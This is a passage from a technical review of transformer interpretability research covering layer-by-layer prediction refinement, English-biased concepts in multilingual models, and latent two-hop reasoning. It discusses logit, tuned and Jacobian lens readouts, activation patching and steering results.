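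### Early guesses and late choices

With the tuned lens, readouts converge smoothly on the output, and perplexity falls from layer to layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, by contrast, logit lens readouts moved little towards the output until about halfway through the network, then approached it quickly. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens also became common around the midpoint. They were most numerous about 85% of the way through, after which neurons that lower particular tokens' scores outnumbered them. In some Pythia models, the readout's entropy rose again in the last layers, so the final adjustments sometimes made the prediction less certain.

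The smooth early part of the tuned lens's curve is weak evidence for refinement, because in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens's advantage came from a learned constant. The same problem affects part of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which uses the tuned lens to argue that models guess first and refine later. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about 33% for the final prediction. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these frequent tokens. But a lens that always ranked "the" first would also be wrong most of the time, so a high replacement rate doesn't show that the model itself had made a guess.

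The study's experiments with multiple-choice questions are more convincing. In the first half of the network, the valid answers (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the readout. In the second half, their order changed until the model settled on one. To check this without a lens, the researchers used activation patching on two tasks, exam questions with lettered answers and film reviews to be labelled "positive" or "negative". They took the hidden state from the answer position of a review and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a later one. The switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top.

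This is good evidence that the model fixes the set of possible answers before it settles on one. It doesn't show how the model chooses among them. In the sentiment task, the average readout favoured "positive" up to the last layer.

The layer at which a readout settles also depends on the token. When an answer has several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token takes the most layers to reach the top ranks, presumably because "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text. Function words and punctuation appear earlier than nouns and verbs. Part of this difference may come from the lens, since early readouts favour common tokens in any case.

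### Does the second half compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues studied how layers depend on each other, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much this changed what all later layers added. They also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions.

| Measure | First half of the network | Second half |
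|---|---|---|
| Size of a layer's addition relative to the hidden state | Fairly constant | Much smaller, except in the last few layers |
| Direction of the addition | After the earliest layers, mostly against the existing state | Mostly along the existing state |
| Effect of skipping a layer on what later layers add | Large | Small |
| Effect of skipping a layer on the current prediction | Large | About as large |
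| Effect of skipping a layer on predictions at later positions | Large | Much smaller |
| KL divergence of the logit lens from the output | High | Falls steadily |

The layers in the second half thus matter for the next token but hardly build on each other's results, as we would expect if they gradually refined one prediction. The layers in the first half, by contrast, remove as well as add information, and later layers and positions depend on their output.

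If later layers performed further steps of reasoning, the model should use them more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later positions, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. This average did not rise with the number of steps in a question or with the difficulty of a maths problem. They used only 20 examples at each level, and a problem's difficulty rating is a rough guide to how many steps the network needs, so they could have missed a modest effect.

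They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. That is plausible, but even the best-matching layers may match only partly, and the larger model may compute things that no linear map from the smaller one can predict.

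The transformer architecture doesn't require this pattern. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used deeper layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model on the task mostly did not produce this behaviour. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that easier tokens settle earlier, which is compatible with the claim that depth of computation doesn't depend on difficulty. After the readout settles on an easy token, the remaining layers can do their usual work without changing the top-ranked token. The layer at which a prediction settles therefore shows how soon it was available, not how many layers contributed to it.

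### Correct answers that later layers overturn

Refining a guess doesn't always make it more accurate. Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt's examples contain false answers, the last layers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on SICK, which asks how the meanings of two sentences relate, calibrated accuracy peaked at only 0.40 to 0.45, so even the best layer was wrong more than half the time. This doesn't contradict the formal hypothesis, because the loss measures how well a model predicts the text, not whether its answers are right, and after several false answers, another false answer is a likely continuation.

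Counting letters is a harder case, because nothing in the prompt encourages a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The correct answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama chose about equally among the three. Yet at most layers, linear probes recovered the right count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy on words outside the probes' training data.

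Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the count was lost, tracking the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward sublayer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention sublayer by 9 and the last feed-forward sublayer by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward sublayer.

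They conclude that these components actively suppress a correct answer, but the lens results can't establish that. The results come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead at the end. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability while the correct answer's probability doesn't change. Patching gives the conclusion some independent support. Datta and colleagues took the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt where the model favoured the right count, and inserted it into an altered version of the prompt. This moved the model further away from that count.

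The probes also suggest that much of the problem arises earlier. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, than at the word itself. The model only partly carried information about the count from the word to the end of the prompt, so the right count may never have become its leading guess.

### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The strongest version of this idea, that one guess steadily improves through every layer, doesn't fit the evidence. Early layers build features that carry little information about the next token, and the frequent tokens that a lens shows there may not be guesses. Gradual refinement describes the second half of the layers much better, at least in the open models tested so far. Those layers make small, largely independent additions that bring the distribution closer to the model's final output, whether or not that output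 is correct. Jastrzębski and colleagues had already found a similar division in image networks.

The two kinds of work overlap, however. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes four stages but notes that their boundaries are fuzzy and that individual tokens may progress differently. A division at the midpoint fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 poorly, because abstract concepts fill the Jacobian lens's readouts until about 92% of the way through the model, and swapping those concepts changes its answers. A model can therefore refine its prediction of the next word while the same hidden state still carries intermediate results that the model has not yet used.

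## Do multilingual models work in English inside?

When Meta's Llama-2 translates the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word *flower* in the middle layers and the Chinese word 花 only near the end. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2 models to test the common assumption that a model trained mostly on English translates its input into English, works out the answer there and translates it back at the end. They reached a more qualified conclusion, which most later experiments support.

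### *Flower* before 花

English makes up 89.7% of the two trillion tokens in Llama-2's training data. Chinese makes up only 0.13%, though that is still about 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers, on three tasks:

- **Translation:** the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word without one. Other prompts start from German or Russian.
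- **Repetition:** the prompt gives four Chinese words twice each, then a fifth word once.
- **Cloze:** the prompt gives two sentences with a missing word and the answers, then a third sentence without its answer. One describes something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer. Wendler and colleagues found 139 Chinese words in Llama-2's vocabulary that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. This let them use the logit lens to read the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out any word that starts with the same token as its English translation.

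"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because the lens's translators would learn to turn an English-looking state into the model's final Chinese prediction, which would hide the English.

The translation and cloze results were similar for all three models. Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's rose slowly and overtook it near the end. The table shows these three phases for the 70-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese.

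| | Layers 1–40 | Layers 41–70 | Layers 71–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More probable word | Neither | English | Chinese |
| Entropy of the readout | About 14 bits, close to uniform | 1–2 bits | Low |
| Token energy | About 20% | About 20% | Rises to about 30% |

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state lies along directions that affect token logits. Wendler and colleagues average the squared cosine similarity between the state and every row of W_U, divide by the same average taken between the rows themselves, and take the square root, so a typical row has a token energy of about 100%. A token energy of 20% means most of the state lies in directions that barely affect any token's logit, so the logit lens misses most of what the middle layers contain.

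Wendler and colleagues interpret the early layers as joining word pieces and building a better description of the input. They propose that the state in the middle layers represents a concept, together with information about the context and the target language. English words for that concept score highest because so much of the training was in English that their rows in W_U lie closest to it. The last layers convert the concept into a word of the target language and discard the rest. On this view, the model works with concepts biased towards English rather than with English words.

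### Three explanations for the English words

The readouts fit at least two other explanations. The model might produce the English word and then translate it. Or the English might come from the vocabulary. Many English words have their own token, while words in other languages are often split into several, so an English word may be the only whole word the lens can show.

A small example shows why the lens can't distinguish an English word from a shared concept. Suppose the first number in a hidden state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. The rows of W_U are (3, 1) for *flower* and (2, −2) for 花.

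| State | Contents | Logit of *flower* | Logit of 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The concept, with no language | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | The concept in English | 3.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | The concept in Chinese | 2 | 4 |

The lens ranks *flower* first for both of the top two states, although only one contains anything English. A later layer could turn either state into the third by lowering the second number.

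The vocabulary explains some of the effect. On the repetition task, the Chinese word rose as fast as the English one or faster, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the detour through English seems weaker where a language has its own tokens. But the vocabulary can't explain all of it, because the Chinese words in the translation and cloze tasks were also single tokens, and English still came first.

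### Models trained mainly on other languages

If English appears only because it dominates the training data, a model trained on a different mix of languages should show a different language in its intermediate layers. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 with two Japanese models, all with 13 billion parameters. They ran Wendler and colleagues' three tasks on 166 sets of matching words. For words of several tokens, they fed in the tokens one at a time and multiplied the lens probabilities for each.

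*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary Wikipedia text instead of word puzzles. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. The paper also tested BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese data.

| Model | Training data | Language in the middle layers |
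|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese when the text is Japanese |
| Baichuan-2 | Mainly Chinese | Chinese, even when the text is English |
| BLOOM | A fairly balanced mix of languages | No clear language |

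So English itself is not special. The language that the middle layers favour also depends on the output language. When LLM-jp had to answer in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, its middle layers favoured Japanese over English. When it had to answer in French, they favoured English. A model that always translated into one internal language would not switch like this. Swallow, however, showed more Japanese when translating into French than into Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess why.

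The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training data from that of vocabulary, though. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's has 43,176 and LLM-jp's has 96,867, and the extra tokens presumably include many Japanese words. Japanese may therefore be more visible in Swallow and LLM-jp partly because the lens can show more Japanese words.

BLOOM is the most informative case. Wu and colleagues took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the hidden states at the end of each sentence. In the middle layers, translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, even in BLOOM. The logit lens mostly decoded BLOOM's middle layers into symbols with no clear meaning, but it works badly on BLOOM in general, so this is weak evidence that those layers don't use a particular language. The similarity result doesn't depend on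 the lens. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a compatible result, that shared middle-layer representations are largely independent of the mix of languages in training.

English words also appear when the input isn't in any human language. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favour "and", which is how an English speaker would continue a list. Wu and colleagues also used English number words to change the model's arithmetic. Given "4=1+", a model normally writes 3. They added the difference between the hidden states for "two" and "three" at the plus sign. At the most effective strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then added another term to reach the correct total, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of cases. The output contained only digits and symbols, so the intervention with number words changed a representation of quantity that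 the model also uses for numerals.

The intermediate layers of more recent models also reflect the languages in their training data. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, applied the logit lens to the first token of models' written reasoning. It found many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward in CAT-Thinking. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, not causal.

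### Changing the concept and keeping the language

Activation patching can show whether a model stores the concept and the output language separately. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B with pairs of translation prompts. For example, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs.

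Patching before layer 12 changed nothing, and the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Patching between layers 12 and 16 made it answer "lemon" in Italian, and patching from about layer 16 made it answer "book" in Italian. The state at the last token thus acquires the output language before the concept. By layer 12 of 32, it already encodes that the answer should be in Italian, long before the logit lens shows a word of the target language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model works in English and chooses the target language at the last moment.

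Their second experiment tested whether the concept has a common form in different languages. They ran prompts that translate "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the hidden states at the last token of the word. When they patched this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when they patched in the state from a single source prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such gain. The improvement also appeared in other models, including Qwen 1.5, Mistral and Aya 23, which has multilingual training data.

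Dumas and colleagues take this as evidence for concepts that don't depend on language. It is good evidence against a separate representation for each language, but it doesn't rule out that the model works in English, because the average would work just as well if the model converted all five words into the English *book*.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a causal example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words *big*, *bigger* and *Chinese* alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then exchanged the directions for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, using the same swap that turned *Soccer* into *Rugby*. The model answered 长 ("long"), still in Chinese.

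At least on this prompt, the English words can't be just a by-product of the vocabulary, because changing what they stand for changed the answer. But the swap would also work if the model stored a concept of size shared across languages. That concept would make the model more likely to say *big* in English text, and the lens's direction for *big* captures whatever has that effect. *Chinese* appeared separately, which fits the patching result that concept and output language are distinct parts of the state.

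Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the strongest case that multilingual models work in English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens's readouts. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which has the most multilingual training data of the four. Nouns and verbs were the most likely to appear in English first. In Llama and Aya, words such as "of" and "the" rarely did, which suggests that these models don't compose an English sentence and then translate it.

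Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They infer that the models choose these words in English. A simpler explanation is that a model trained mostly on English yields a cleaner vector from English sentences. Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with words like "good" and "bad", and found that English vectors worked only about as well as vectors from the language of the text.

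The evidence favours shared concepts that lie closer to the dominant training language. These concepts aren't completely language-neutral, since Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same topic in different languages were similar but each kept a language-specific part.

### Latin letters without English words

Some intermediate tokens are not English. *RomanLens* (2025) finds that when Llama-2 13B translates into Ukrainian, pieces of the Ukrainian word appear in Latin letters before they appear in Cyrillic. For добро ("good"), "bro" appears in the middle to upper layers before "бро". The paper shows similar examples for Greek, Hebrew and the Arabic script.

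Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied the same effect in transliteration, where a model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. They asked Llama-2 13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Readouts from the upper layers showed the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters. If the model were pivoting through English, *tiger* should have appeared instead. The Latin pieces probably serve as a common way to represent spelling or sound, although their presence in a readout doesn't show that the model needs them.

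The tokenizer also affects what the lens can show. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama-2 for this illustration because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits them into byte-level pieces, so the readout is fragmentary. The absence of a Hindi word from a Llama-3 readout is therefore weak evidence that the state is closer to English than to Hindi.

They found an asymmetry between scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they copied the outputs of five attention heads, most of them in late layers, from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on the same text in Latin letters. The model always switched to Devanagari when they did this at every generated token, and in 36% of cases when they did it only at the first. For the switch from Devanagari to Latin letters, no small set of heads stood out. A vector computed from Hindi and Arabic also pushed Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin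 letters. Reversing the vector pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script, so the reversed vector doesn't encode one particular script. These results suggest that Latin letters are the default and that switching to other scripts requires a dedicated mechanism.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds a similar default when the source is English and the target is Norwegian Nynorsk, a written standard with far fewer users than Bokmål. The logit lens assigned English function words such as "the" 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic stayed at 10% or less until layer 23, then reached 38% at the next layer. Activation patching gave roughly the same timing. Some of the English may carry over from the source text, which could explain why function words appear here but rarely in Schut and colleagues'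 results for Llama and Aya.

### Languages with little training data

Shared concepts should help languages with little training data, because a model can apply what it learned in English without learning it again. But sharing can also bring in facts that are wrong for the target culture. Zhong and colleagues asked, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when the American school year begins, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, the wrong answer appeared at a single layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. This is one example, and the final answer was right, but a model with weaker knowledge of the target culture might never correct the mistake.

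The bias doesn't extend to every decision. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) used the logit lens to follow models as they chose which of several documents to cite. The models generally preferred documents in the language of the question throughout, rather than favouring English ones first and then switching. However, *I play of the cello* (2026) cites earlier findings that models overuse English-like vocabulary and sentence structure when generating text in other languages.

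It is also unclear how far the sharing extends. Most of the experiments above use everyday nouns in languages with billions of training tokens. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, provide a more direct test with 31 languages. For each language, they computed the direction in Qwen3-32B that separates the model's default behaviour as an assistant from states in which it plays a character, and compared it with the English direction. The cosine similarity was 0.911 for Spanish but 0.378 for Swahili. It averaged 0.846 for languages with the most web text and 0.577 for those with the least. Two separate computations of the Swahili direction had a cosine similarity of 0.886, so random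 variation explains only part of the gap. Errors in the machine-translated prompts, which no person checked, could explain some of the rest.

Yet the Jacobian lens gave much the same English words for most of these directions. When Yoo and colleagues broke each one down into the lens's token directions, the first token was *recommendations* or *policies* in 26 of the languages. A familiar English word in a readout therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction found in English will work equally well in Swahili.

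## Can the steps of unspoken reasoning be read between layers?

To translate *fleur* into Chinese, a model needs one unspoken concept, the flower, but some questions require an unspoken fact. One example is the two-hop question "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop identifies the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second recalls his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity because he connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that has to answer with its next token can't write his name first, so any step through Stevie Wonder has to happen between layers.

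As with *Mars* and *red*, the model may also answer without that step, because it learned the question and its answer together or because it links the song title directly to the answer.

### Scoring the recall of a name

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They applied the logit lens at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, here "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their recall score is the log-probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the entity's name, "Stevie".

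Some names score higher than others regardless of the text, so they compared each question with an altered version that no longer describes Stevie Wonder. They replaced either the song with "Thriller" or the relation with "a plagiarist of". If the original question gave "Stevie" the higher score, they counted this as evidence of the first hop. This would happen half the time by chance.

At the best layer for each comparison in the 7-billion-parameter model, the original scored higher than the version with a different song in 71% of cases, and higher than the version with a different relation in 63%. In the largest model, the figures were 78% and 76%. But the 71% comes from the last of the smaller model's 32 layers, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. The score there measures how likely the model is to write "Stevie" straight after the song title, which is weak evidence of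 a hidden step. The 63% comes from layer 20 and is more informative.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output on the two-hop question with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The more the model relies on what it knows about the singer, the more similar the two distributions should be. They nudged the hidden state h in the direction that raises the recall score r fastest:

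h′ = h + α ∇r(h)

They then checked whether the two outputs became more similar as α increased from zero. At the best layer, this happened in 64% of cases in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% in a model with random weights. Larger models were thus better at the first hop but not at the second.

The smallest model passed both tests in 46% of cases with a changed song and 38% with a changed relation, compared with 25% expected by chance. But two unrelated tests with pass rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time, and with pass rates of 63% and 64%, they would do so 40% of the time. So the combined results don't show that the hops work together. The second test also checks only the direction of the change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

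The average combines very different results for different types of question. When a question identified a country by its national anthem and asked for the country's president, the second-hop test succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases in all three models.

### Deleting the bridge entity

In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the bridge entity from the state rather than nudge the state towards it. They first applied the logit lens at the last token of two-hop questions in Llama-2-7B and found that, on average, the bridge entity's probability peaked in an earlier layer than the answer's. *CryptoX* (2025) reports a similar sequence on questions that combine a translation task with an MMLU exam question, where the translation peaks first. The order fits step-by-step reasoning, but a by-product that the model never uses could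 also peak early.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the hidden state. They lowered the logits of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest value of any token, kept all other logits as they were, and looked for a state that would produce this new list. If v is the original list of logits and v* the edited one, the new state is

h* = h + W_U⁺(v* − v)

where W_U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_U. In the toy model with *Paris*, *London* and *the*, the state (2, 0.5) has the logits 4, 1 and −2.5. Deleting *Paris* means asking for −2.5, 1 and −2.5, which no state with two numbers can produce. The closest is (−0.71, 1.04), with logits of −1.42, 2.08 and −0.33. *Paris* falls a long way, but the other two rise. A real model also has far more tokens than dimensions, so deleting a word always disturbs others.

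Deleting the bridge entity between layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-2-7B and in the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. Deleting randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect at any layer. This is good evidence that something along the bridge entity's directions matters to the answer. However, W_U often has similar rows for related words, such as a country and its capital, so deleting the bridge entity may delete part of the answer directly, and deleting random tokens doesn't control for that.

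Li and colleagues also studied questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. The most common error was to give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. For example, when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, Llama-2-7B answered "France".

To repair such errors, they ran the model on a question that names the bridge entity, recorded the output of one attention sublayer in the middle of the network, and edited the sublayer's weights to give the same output on the two-hop question. One example concerns C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective whose creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. Before the edit, the model said Dupin's creator came from France and died in Paris. The edit targeted only the creator's country, but afterwards the model also said he died in Baltimore. This suggests that the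 edit restored Poe as the bridge entity rather than just inserting "American". Over the whole set, the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong one in 35.7% of reworded questions before the edit and 52.9% after it.

### Answers that skip a step

The model's original answer about Dupin seems to come from a shortcut that links the detective directly to France. The shortcut was easy to notice because the answer was wrong. When a shortcut gives the right answer, we can't distinguish it from reasoning by the answer alone.

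Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened their questions for two kinds of shortcut. One question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They also gave the model "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out the relation. If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question. Depending on the model, this removed about 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions.

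The filter detects models that can answer from only part of the question, but not a model that learned the complete combination as a single fact, perhaps from a biography that describes Yoko Ono as the wife of the man who performed "Imagine".

Success rates can be much lower on questions designed to rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, succeeded on 8.4% and 7.6% of cases. Their rates were 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. An average over all questions therefore depends heavily on which types the researchers include. This would also be true for newer models, which may do better.

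### Bridge entities that arrive too late

Biran and colleagues studied why models fail on questions when they know both facts. They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a second prompt and lets the model describe it. They chose this method because the logit lens often missed the bridge entity in early layers even when the state encoded it. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the question. For each model, they used between 172 and 656 questions that it had answered correctly and between 202 and 595 that it had failed.

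The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable and the share of failed questions that the researchers could fix by back-patching, a technique explained below.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, correct questions | Bridge entity, failed questions | Answer, correct questions | Fixed by back-patching at "Imagine" | Fixed by back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
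| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the song title before the answer appeared at the end of the question. Biran and colleagues also found signs that this information moves from the title to the end of the question, mostly in the middle layers. For example, blocking attention from the last token to the song title in a window of seven layers could change the answer.

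The order is less clear at the last token alone. In Llama 3 70B, the bridge entity first became readable there at layer 35.2 on average, later than the answer. The model may pass only some information about John Lennon to that token, or it may start using his name before Patchscopes can detect it there.

The proposed explanation for the failures is that a model stores many facts in its earlier layers. If it identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. The table only partly supports this. In four models, the bridge entity appeared later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right, but in the other two it appeared earlier.

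Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The researchers record the hidden state at a late layer, run the same question again, and insert that state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model can process it with layers it has already passed through. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions.

These percentages are inflated because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, and a disturbance that switches the model between a few plausible answers will sometimes produce the right one by luck. The layers that worked are more informative, since the most successful patches at the last token moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as we would expect if late states depended on facts stored in earlier layers. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical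 method, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they expect that having the model write out its steps would work far better.

### Models that loop their layers

Looped transformers are designed to run the same layers several times, which back-patching does through manual intervention. The last layer's output returns to the first layer, so intermediate results pass from one round to the next as hidden vectors instead of words. In one of the small models that Liang and colleagues trained to follow chains of relations, the logit lens decoded the current entity after every round.

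In their second design, the intermediate results move along the input, so the entity reached after the fifth relation can be read at that relation's position. They trained this model on chains of up to 11 steps and tested it on chains of 14. The lens gave entities within the training range peak probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00, and those at steps 12 and 13 about 0.90 to 0.92. To check that the model used these states, they replaced the one at the fifth relation with a state from a chain with the same relations but a different starting entity. The model then gave the other chain's final answer in 73.4% of 64 cases.

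Training rewarded only the final answer, so the model didn't have to represent the steps in readable form. Liang and colleagues found that both designs sometimes reached correct answers by exploiting the structure of a task, without representing every intermediate result.

One of their tasks shows how this is possible. Each step multiplies a running number by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number M. If an input is a multiple of M, that step's result is 1 whatever came before, so a model could ignore all the earlier steps and still get the right answer. These models have only three layers and solve artificial tasks, so the lens may show the steps of a large looped language model less clearly.

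### Swapping the bridge entity in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most convincing evidence from a large model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows *spider* in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

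Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top answer changed to the correct one for the new bridge entity. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The objection to Li and colleagues' deletions applies here too, since the direction for *spider* might contain some of the direction for *8*. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the bridge entities or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only because it carried part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

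Another experiment built a vector for the bridge entity without using the lens. The researchers averaged the hidden states from several prompts that imply the entity through different clues, then subtracted the average for all entities. They split this vector into a J-space part, which a few of the lens's token directions can reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

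| What the researchers swapped, in 90 two-hop prompts | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens's directions for the two entities | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the entity's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part that the lens can read has most of the effect on the answer, although most of the information about the entity lies outside it.

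### Three numbers in sequence

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which requires computing 21 and then 42. The model correctly answered 49. The Jacobian lens showed none of the three numbers in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together and separated only at about 71% depth, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

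The three numbers rise together at first, so a high rank alone doesn't show that the model has finished a step. The order in which they reach first place is more informative. Activation patching also showed that the model depends on the intermediate values at the depths where the lens found them. This result is important because, in the earlier test on number words, swapping the lens's directions never changed the answer at normal strength.

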